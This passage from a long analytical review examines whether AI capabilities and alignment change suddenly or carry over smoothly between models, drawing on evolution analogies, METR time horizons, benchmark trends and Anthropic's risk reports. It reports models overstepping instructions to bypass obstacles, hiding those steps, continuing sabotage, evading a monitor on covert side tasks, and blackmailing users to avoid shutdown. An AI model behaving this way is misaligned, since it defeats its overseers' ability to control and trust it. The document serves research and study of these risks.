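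Pope expects an AI to have difficulty mastering a new field without gathering new data from it. Byrnes replies that good judgement would also reduce this difficulty. He argues that researchers need judgement to decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean, so some scientists make far more progress per measurement than others. An AI with excellent judgement might also discover a lot in published data that people have analysed badly.

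Byrnes thought the models of January 2025 lacked the full loop partly because a model that detected a mistake couldn't permanently correct its stored knowledge. If a new training method supplies the missing part, it could matter as much as culture did. Pope has accepted that better algorithms or autonomous learning are more likely to cause a sudden jump than a repeat of the human mechanism is. He and Byrnes therefore disagree more about whether human history is a reason to expect a jump than about whether AI could make one.

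### Did humans abandon evolution's goal?

Soares defended the conclusion about goals in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He asks whether readers would let someone replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that led them to safe, fertile places more efficiently. He also asks whether they would agree to die at once if something made from their atoms would then spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone who wanted only genetic fitness would accept both offers, but hardly anyone would.

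Soares distinguishes this modest claim from a stronger one, that the future would be bad if an AI cared about goodness only as much as people care about genetic fitness. The thought experiments are convincing on the modest claim. The stronger claim also requires that small differences between an AI's aims and human values would grow as the AI gained power. Soares supports this premise by arguing that concepts that agree in ordinary cases often diverge in extreme ones, but human evolution provides only one example.

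In an essay that Byrnes discusses, Kaj Sotala argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't the goal of selection. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets all the pale ones, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half the dark ones reproduce. In one worked example, copies of the gene variant for pale colour multiply 45-fold and copies of the dark variant 32.5-fold. Those numbers are the variants' fitness, but the breeder was selecting for pale moths. The traits that natural selection favours also change. Dark moths spread in England when factories covered the cities in soot, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner.

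Sotala thinks selection gave people many separate desires, including for sex, for children and for their children's welfare. Most people still have them. If those desires are what selection produced, they survived an enormous growth in capability, which would be mild evidence that an AI's trained motives could survive similar growth.

One objection is that moths didn't change colour at random. Each change helped them to survive and reproduce, so it is reasonable to describe the changes as serving reproduction. A more important objection is that a motive can stay the same while its effects change, as with the taste for beautiful views in Byrnes's example. The evidence on the carry-over probability *t* is therefore mixed. Human drives carried over, but many of their effects on reproduction did not, and an observer who had recorded only the effects would have predicted badly. Sotala accepts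 that trained behaviour may stop having its intended results in new circumstances, but he rejects the stronger claim that it will go catastrophically wrong by default.

People also disagree about whether the observer would have had any warning. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people had not yet broken with genetic fitness when farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff. On those figures, someone could have watched the first 80 percent of the takeoff and concluded that nothing was wrong. But people limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists found that 54 of 141 births had ended in infanticide. An attentive observer of early humans might have noticed that they would put other things ahead of having as many children as possible.

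Jacob Cannell goes further than Sotala in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He judges evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes, which he puts at more than 10,000 times the number for a typical species of great ape. If growing intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, he would expect archaeologists to find the ruins of intelligent species that had died out.

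The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the population's total size. A gene could make its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. That gene will spread to every member of the species, even if the species then dies out. Cannell answered that competition between larger groups works against such genes. TekhneMakre thinks that selection within a species has a much stronger effect.

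A large population is weak evidence of alignment for another reason. Given instrumental convergence, even a species with no interest in its genes might use technology to gain power, and multiply for a while as a result. Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) suggests that natural selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever continues to exist, and that humanity may do astonishingly well by that standard if it spreads through the galaxy. The same objection undermines this argument, because a badly misaligned AI could also spread through the galaxy.

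Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre came to think that "misaligned" is the wrong word because evolution has no goals about the long-run future. The replacement term was "selection-misaligned", which describes an agent that pursues something other than what the process selected for. The new term keeps the useful part of the analogy without implying that evolution has intentions.

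Cannell based his argument on populations. Many individual humans leave no children, but their failures average out across the species. He conceded that the comparison fails if the first AI past some level suddenly takes over the world, which he likened to one medieval person doing so by magic. He gave a 50 to 90 percent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, which leaves a 10 to 50 percent chance of failure in the scenario that worries Soares most.

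### Breeders and absent designers

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding rather than natural selection, because developers can choose what to reward, as breeders do. People have bred dogs to be much friendlier than wolves. Christiano had made a similar comparison in 2022. He thought humans bred for being friendly and accepting correction would probably have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might fail far beyond it. A MIRI staff member replied that selection works only on what the selector can detect. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily distinguish orange from green, and developers may have similar blind spots.

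Gradient descent also differs from both breeding and natural selection in how much information it can store. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the human genome has about 3 billion bases. At two bits each, that is 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly. They think this makes the outlook worse, because evolution had so little room that it sometimes made people genuinely friendly as a simple way to make them look friendly, whereas a large network can store the appearance of friendliness in many separate patterns.

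*Selective breeding* draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. A genome can't easily encode an idea as complex as human welfare, but a language model can learn it, and training can connect it to the model's behaviour. The essay grants that a model could learn what people want without adopting it as a goal. The extra capacity allows either outcome, so predicting which will occur requires evidence about networks.

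Pope adds that each person learns from birth in the environment of their own time, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one system before and after deployment. Mowshowitz doesn't find this reassuring. He argues that if values depend so heavily on the details of training, developers who keep changing those details should expect the values to change too.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He instead imagines a designer called Ev who wants humans to have high genetic fitness. She gives them sensible drives, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and leaves. When she returns, she finds video games, virtual friends and people taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she designed. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that selection acts on units of heredity rather than on particular molecules, so even people who replaced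 their DNA with another material might not have departed from what evolution selects for. Byrnes argues that such a change would surprise Ev, though whether it pleased or horrified her would depend on what she had in mind.

Unlike Ev, developers can stay and watch what their system does. Byrnes considers this difference more important than their ability to test better before release, because no test can cover options the system has yet to invent. His story is most worrying for systems that work for long periods without close supervision.

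### How much one case can show

Mowshowitz thinks Pope goes too far in saying that human evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if humans had developed gradually over millions of years and now consciously pursued genetic fitness, people would have taken that as evidence against a sharp left turn in AI, so what actually happened must count as evidence for one. Pope replies that his mechanism made the human jump almost certain whether or not learning processes have a general tendency to jump, so the jump can't favour either hypothesis.

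Both arguments are valid, and how far someone should update depends on how confident they should be in Pope's mechanism. Suppose someone initially assigns a 20 percent probability to a general tendency that would have made the human jump certain. Without that tendency, the jump was still certain if Pope is right about the mechanism, but had a 5 percent chance if he is wrong.

| Confidence in Pope's mechanism | Belief in a general tendency after seeing the human jump |
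|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 100% | 20% |

The doubts about animal culture make it unreasonable to be certain of Pope's argument, so Mowshowitz is right that human evolution is still some evidence for a sudden jump. But a 50% chance that Pope is right removes most of that evidence's weight.

Even if AI development were the same kind of process as human evolution, a single case would give a very imprecise estimate of how likely a jump is. If all probabilities of a jump, from 0 to 100 percent, seemed equally plausible at first, observing one jump in one trial would leave a 95 percent range of about 16 to 99 percent. Human evolution is a good reason not to call a sudden jump impossible, but the history of AI is a better guide to how likely one is because it offers many more cases.

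## Whether AI capabilities have advanced smoothly or in jumps

Human evolution is a single case, but researchers have scored many AI models on the same tests since 2019. Some charts of these scores show a straight line, while others show a sudden bend or an apparent jump. The shape depends on what the axes measure, so charts of the same models sometimes differ.

Progress can look sudden when plotted against time but gradual when plotted against training effort. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman Go in about a day, which looks vertical on a chart of years. But it played millions of games against itself in that time, and its strength rises step by step on a chart of games played. Training effort is the better measure for judging whether intermediate systems exist, though calendar time is better for judging whether anyone has time to study them.

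Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what is measured. A score on one benchmark can jump while an average over many benchmarks hardly changes, and the practical effect can stay near zero until a system is good enough to use. Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version had little effect on laboratory work, but AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing experiments.

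An abrupt rise in AI capabilities can be steep but continuous, rather than a true jump. Systems of intermediate capability then still exist, but they arrive sooner than anyone extrapolating the earlier trend would have expected.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

For a while the best-known evidence of jumps came from language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and larger versions did sharply better.

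Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 percent of the apparent jumps involved two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

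For example, suppose a task has 20 steps, one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. The chance of success is then the accuracy on each step raised to the power of 20.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps out of 20 | Chance of completing the 20-step task | Task length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 0.9 | 18 | 12% | 7 steps |
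| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 19.98 | 98% | 693 steps |

The improvement looks modest when measured by correct steps, which rise from 16 to 19.8, but the ability to complete tasks seems to appear suddenly, from almost nothing.

Schaeffer and colleagues made emergence less mysterious, but it still matters because a customer who needs a working program, or a criminal who needs to get through every layer of a bank's security, cares about the whole task. Their result makes some jumps predictable. Developers who know the accuracy per step and the number of steps can foresee the leap from 1 to 82 percent. However, they rarely know either figure for a task that no model has yet completed, and real steps aren't independent, since a model that detects its own mistakes can correct them.

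### Longer tasks

The last column of the table resembles the 50 percent time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This wasn't a sharp limit, since on tasks of roughly that length GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

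METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later revision, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

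These figures fit a steady trend fairly well. Going from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 40 hours takes about 4.1 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is 15 months, so a steady trend starting in August 2025 would reach 40 hours in November 2026. METR changed its set of tasks in between, partly because it considered readings above 16 hours unreliable on the old set, so the close match is partly luck.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress.

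A straight line on METR's chart may also hide changes in the underlying ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises with length. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. If ability had improved at a constant rate, horizons should have grown quickly from 3 to 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

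Progress is also slower on work that computers can't check automatically. In METR's latest report, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Krakovna and colleagues had this kind of gap in mind when they suggested that one missing skill might hold back many others. If models quickly gained good judgement, a model that could already do a week of programming would become far more useful, and the practical effect could jump.

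### Different measures bend at different times

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes came at roughly the same time as reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress may therefore have sped up most in the kinds of work that developers were training models to do.

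The newest evidence comes from pretraining, an earlier stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At those rates, over 60 percent of the decline since the end of 2022 came after February 2026. Other ways of fitting the trend make the later decline between four and ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*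 (2026).

The loss barely moved in 2024, when the capability indices began rising faster, and the indices show no similar acceleration to match the change in loss in 2026. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. According to Techkoll's summary, METR researchers also hypothesise that models differ in how well they use long outputs, so test scores can rise even when the loss stays the same.

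One explanation of OpenAI's bend is a backlog of research. In the forum thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had not levelled off beforehand. One would expect this difference if OpenAI had been catching up. OpenAI's bend might largely disappear if it were plotted against research effort instead of years.

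It might also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into units.

### What has happened inside the companies

In November, METR also published an assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The plausible range for the overall speed-up is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most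 of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

dprkay (2026) replotted the published points in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up once, in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's once, in late 2025, each time by a factor of about two. Anthropic may have received the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case the second speedup is little evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

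Google DeepMind's record looks smoother. In October 2026 the company reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

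In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements needn't conflict. If people were finding it harder to come up with improvements, help from AI could have kept the index rising at its old rate. Progress can therefore look smooth even when its causes have changed a lot.

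| Measure | When its pace changed | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | About 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon | October 2024 | About 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's internal index | October 2025 | About 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | About 7 times |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | No change reported by October 2026 | Steady |

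None of these measures shows a clear gap with no models in it. OpenAI released several models while its loss was falling steeply, so researchers had intermediate systems to study, though not for long.

Training compute would be a poor guide to how smoothly capabilities advance. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Companies buy computing power in fairly predictable amounts, but a new algorithmic idea can improve capabilities very little or a great deal. This makes a sudden jump easier to imagine but doesn't show that one is likely, because many small improvements still add up to a smooth curve.

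### Could the slope keep getting steeper?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what Anthropic's speed-up would require if AI caused it. Capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. This takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on its previous trend, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra guesses that the current labour speed-up is closer to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

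AI progress could accelerate if faster research produces AI systems that are better at research. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated by how much in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They considered the initial speed-up from fully automating research, how quickly returns would diminish, and how much room software has left to improve. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in under a year at about 60 percent, and of more than ten years at about 20 percent. Those figures count only better software, so additional computing power would add to them.

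Feedback of this kind can look like a jump even though progress is continuous. Suppose AI software takes six months to double in efficiency, and each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The first ten doublings take about 27 months, and the next ten take less than three. The software still passes through every level of efficiency, but it spends only days at most of the later ones. Physical limits or a shortage of computing power would eventually end the process, and the important question is whether they would do so before it became dangerous.

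Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the Anthropic findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. He rejects the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, because the pace of progress has already roughly doubled without being held back by one, though this bottleneck could still appear later. Some of the recent gains may also have come from an unusually productive period for reinforcement learning, which may not last.

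### Mathematics as a test case

People most often cite mathematics as the field where AI has leapt ahead. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had been more optimistic than most about AI's progress. He had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

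That is an error of 62 percentage points, but it needn't mean that ability jumped. When Glazer, Erdil and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* (2024), leading models solved under 2 percent of the problems. The odds of solving a problem have therefore gone from about 1 to 49 to about 16 to 1. If they had grown at a constant rate over those 22 months, they would have doubled every 2.3 months, with these results:

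| Date | Score if the odds grow at a constant rate |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% |
| May 2025 | 11% |
| September 2025 | 29% |
| December 2025 | 51% |
| May 2026 | 82% |
| September 2026 | 94% |

On this curve, models reach Todd's figure more than a year early while following a steady trend. The calculation shows only that the scores can be explained without a jump, because it uses just the first and last results, and a smooth curve can fit any two points.

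AI then began to solve open problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in November 2026. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In early December, Techkoll reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

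Proofs are scored all or nothing, because a proof that is 95 percent complete leaves the conjecture open. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which builds on a proof by an Anthropic model, shows how such a score can jump while a continuous measure barely changes. It reduces the exponent in the running time of one classic problem from 2 to 1.9992. The gain in speed is negligible, but it refutes the hypothesis that no such gain was possible, on which computer scientists had based many other results.

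The order in which AI has helped solve mathematical problems looks more like fast, steady progress than a jump. If AI had suddenly become far better than all mathematicians, one might expect the remaining great problems to be solved at about the same time, but P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture were still open in late November. Between August and November, AI-assisted work used a technique from 2006 to raise the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how many independent rational solutions it has, from at least 29 to at least 32. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows how much harder the open problems are.

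For mathematicians, however, the practical effect was close to a jump. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. Mathematicians would have had about a year to prepare for this if they had understood what the rise in scores from 2 to 30 percent meant.

### What do predictions of a steep curve rule out?

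Soares argued in 2018 that a record of smooth progress in existing systems was irrelevant. He expected different teams to build AI in different ways, and some new systems to improve extremely steeply when they first started to work. He thought a new system would sometimes "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon". He compared this steep early improvement to that of Google's search engine, which must have improved fastest between not working and working a little. He also noted that AlphaZero's designers had taken apart and rebuilt AlphaGo's architecture, rather than just giving AlphaGo more training.

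Reasoning models give Soares some support, since a new way of training did make capabilities improve faster. But they improved only about twice as fast, which is far from an AI mastering every field within hours. His view would be wrong if AI became dangerous through a long series of modest improvements to existing systems. Testing this requires deciding in advance what counts as a new kind of system. Greenblatt is willing to call the move from game-playing agents such as DeepMind's MuZero to language models continuous, because both use machine learning and benchmark scores showed no great break. Byrnes finds this baffling, because the two pose such different alignment problems.

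Yudkowsky remarks that somebody can always fit a smooth trend to events afterwards. He imagines survivors of an AI catastrophe drawing a curve through the last three years and agreeing that everything went according to trend. This remark is compatible with any history. His more substantial claim is that people can seldom predict such events beforehand. "One day the Wright Flyer flew," he writes, and nobody could have predicted when from earlier trends in transport.

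That claim can be tested, and the results so far are mixed. In its original report of March 2025, METR suggested from only six models that horizons might have begun to double every three to five months. The current figure of 3.6 months falls within that range. But Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI overall. When OpenAI released its loss data, Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". He is right that someone can forecast a curve without knowing what a system at a given point on it can do. To use the curve as a warning, developers would need to know roughly where on it takeover becomes possible. Smooth growth in capability also doesn't guarantee that propensity will change smoothly.

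Economic growth offers a clearer test. Christiano predicted in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual 3 percent or so. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay ordinary until AI abruptly ends the world, so four years of growth near 19 percent would be strong evidence against his view. The lack of a boom so far favours neither man, because both allow for a period of ordinary growth first.

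Yudkowsky made a riskier prediction in a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He suspected that networks trained by gradient descent would remain worse at science than a "village idiot" unless they acquired much more general intelligence. Such networks now prove famous conjectures, so either he was wrong or today's models have a good deal of the general intelligence he meant. His defenders can point to the judgement tasks that models still fail and say that the essential part is missing. If it is not missing, some of the transition that Soares warned about has already taken place over several years and many models, and the behaviour of those models is direct evidence about Soares's prediction.

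## Whether good behaviour has carried over from one AI model to the next

AI companies already use the behaviour of one model to predict the behaviour of the next. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners for cyberdefence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers whether the model might sabotage safety research, copy itself to outside computers or otherwise make a later catastrophe more likely. The company rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It judged the risk to be low partly because earlier Claude models had shown no sign of dangerous goals.

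### How Anthropic argues from earlier models

Anthropic believes that none of its earlier models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough at deception to hide harmful goals reliably through heavy use. If one of them had been consistently pursuing such goals, people would have noticed warning signs, and Anthropic has seen none. It infers that its way of building models tends to produce models without such goals, and it thinks it built Mythos Preview similarly enough to expect the same result.

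Anthropic calls this a "continuity argument" and gives it less weight than before, because the gap in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases. It lists the argument last among three reasons for trusting the model's training. The first is that it monitored the training data for bad behaviour, and the second is that it found no training task likely to reward harmful power-seeking. (An early version of Mythos Preview did much of that checking, and staff reviewed the tasks to which it gave the highest scores.)

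Anthropic admits that someone might have tampered with the training data, in which case the record of earlier models would be weak evidence about the new one. It also admits that a model might do nothing suspicious for many months after its release to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because it would expect to have seen less careful failures first. Its researchers have also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to the normal training didn't readily do so. But they ran those experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

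The first step of the argument gets weaker as models improve, because a clean record is evidence of good goals only if a model with bad goals would have failed to keep one. In a test called SHADE-Arena, researchers tell a model to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. When reasoning at length, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, which is still low. The argument stops working at about Greenblatt's level X, where concealment becomes reliable.

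Good behaviour from Mythos Preview would have been consistent with both views in the wider dispute. Barak thinks propensities change gradually, and Soares expects scores on alignment tests to improve until the sharp left turn happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later Claude Mythos 5, again argues from experience with earlier models, but leaves room for Soares's view by listing among its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had by then raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

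### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with Mythos Preview, describes the model as the best-aligned the company has trained "by essentially all available measures". It also says the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic has released. Anthropic explains this by comparing two mountain guides. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs, and she can take them to more dangerous places.

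Both statements can be true. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an old model does something reckless once in 100,000 tasks and a new one does so once in 500,000. If staff give the new model twenty times as many tasks, it will cause four times as many incidents. Each incident may also do more damage, because a more capable model can get past more obstacles.

The main fault Anthropic found in Mythos Preview was recklessness. When a technical obstacle blocked a difficult task, the model occasionally ignored its instructions and took drastic steps to get round it. Anthropic also saw the model being dishonest about such steps, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two completions per million. All the severe incidents involved early versions of the model, and Anthropic found no evidence that a hidden goal caused them.

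These incidents are a small example of good behaviour in tests failing to carry over to real use. The most worrying ones happened while employees were using the model for work in complicated settings, not during the evaluations. Anthropic had reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, but admits that it didn't know how risky the model was at that point. Anthropic had seen loosely similar cheating during training and couldn't tell how it would generalize.

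The fix is more encouraging for those who think alignment generalises. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this kind of recklessness, but didn't try to copy the settings where it had occurred. Any improvement in those settings therefore had to come from the model applying what it learned in training more widely. Anthropic counts these tasks among the changes that preceded the better-behaved versions.

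Two other results for early versions of Mythos Preview were less reassuring. Andon Labs, an outside tester, ran a simulated business competition in which it told models to maximise profits, and Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than Opus 4.6. Another partner gave the models a partly completed research project that contained small acts of sabotage, and Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage.

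In Anthropic's account, alignment improved along with capability on most measures, so on balance it doesn't describe a sharp left turn. The risk rose because the model could do more and people trusted it with more, which is closer to the before-and-after argument. Anthropic concludes that its safeguards have to improve faster than they have so far. It warns in the system card that without further progress, its methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

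### What the assessment could have missed

Much of this depends on the claim that Anthropic's assessment would probably have caught Mythos Preview if it had been *coherently misaligned*, meaning that it had one consistent set of bad goals that influenced most of what it did. Redwood Research has examined this claim, and argues that current assessments aren't critical because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. On that view, most of the reassurance comes from the low prior probability of a catastrophe, and an unreliable assessment does little harm for now. It would do much more harm if people relied on the same methods for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

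Anthropic holds the claim with only "moderate confidence". If an assessment finds no dangerous propensities, the model may have none, it may have hidden them, or the tests may not have brought them out. Anthropic thinks the first explanation is significantly more likely than the other two together. It is less sure about *context-dependent misalignment*, in which a model behaves badly only in rare circumstances. Such a model is probably less dangerous, because those circumstances may not arise when it could do the most harm, but auditors are also less likely to find the problem.

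A model can also mislead people without a hidden plan. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports no case of Anthropic's models lying in a clear and obviously intentional way. On very hard tasks, however, their output was often extremely misleading, and they sometimes made up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. This is one writer's impression, mostly from work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If it is right, good conduct on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to conduct on the hardest ones, which are also the hardest for people to check.

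In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's view of the model for now, but he thinks a misaligned model could pass all the evaluations with fairly simple strategies if it settled on them during training before anyone noticed. He also doubts that a model that passed every test honestly would turn out well once it was capable enough. Only this second doubt is about carry-over in Soares's sense, because it would remain even if the tests were perfect. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* argues that deploying the model has in effect become the safety test, because it is hard to distinguish misbehaviour with an innocent explanation from real misalignment.

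METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

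METR's reason for agreeing matters more here than the agreement. If a model is safe because it has good goals, its successor may inherit them, but reassurance based on a model's inability to do much harm will disappear as models improve, whatever the value of *t*.

### Blackmail, sabotage and fraud in simulated workplaces

Researchers can check carry-over more directly by putting several models in the same situation. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from across the industry in fictional workplaces and found that some would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. In other scenarios, models took harmful actions involving corporate espionage and murder. Of the failings in these studies, blackmail to avoid shutdown is closest to what instrumental convergence predicts.

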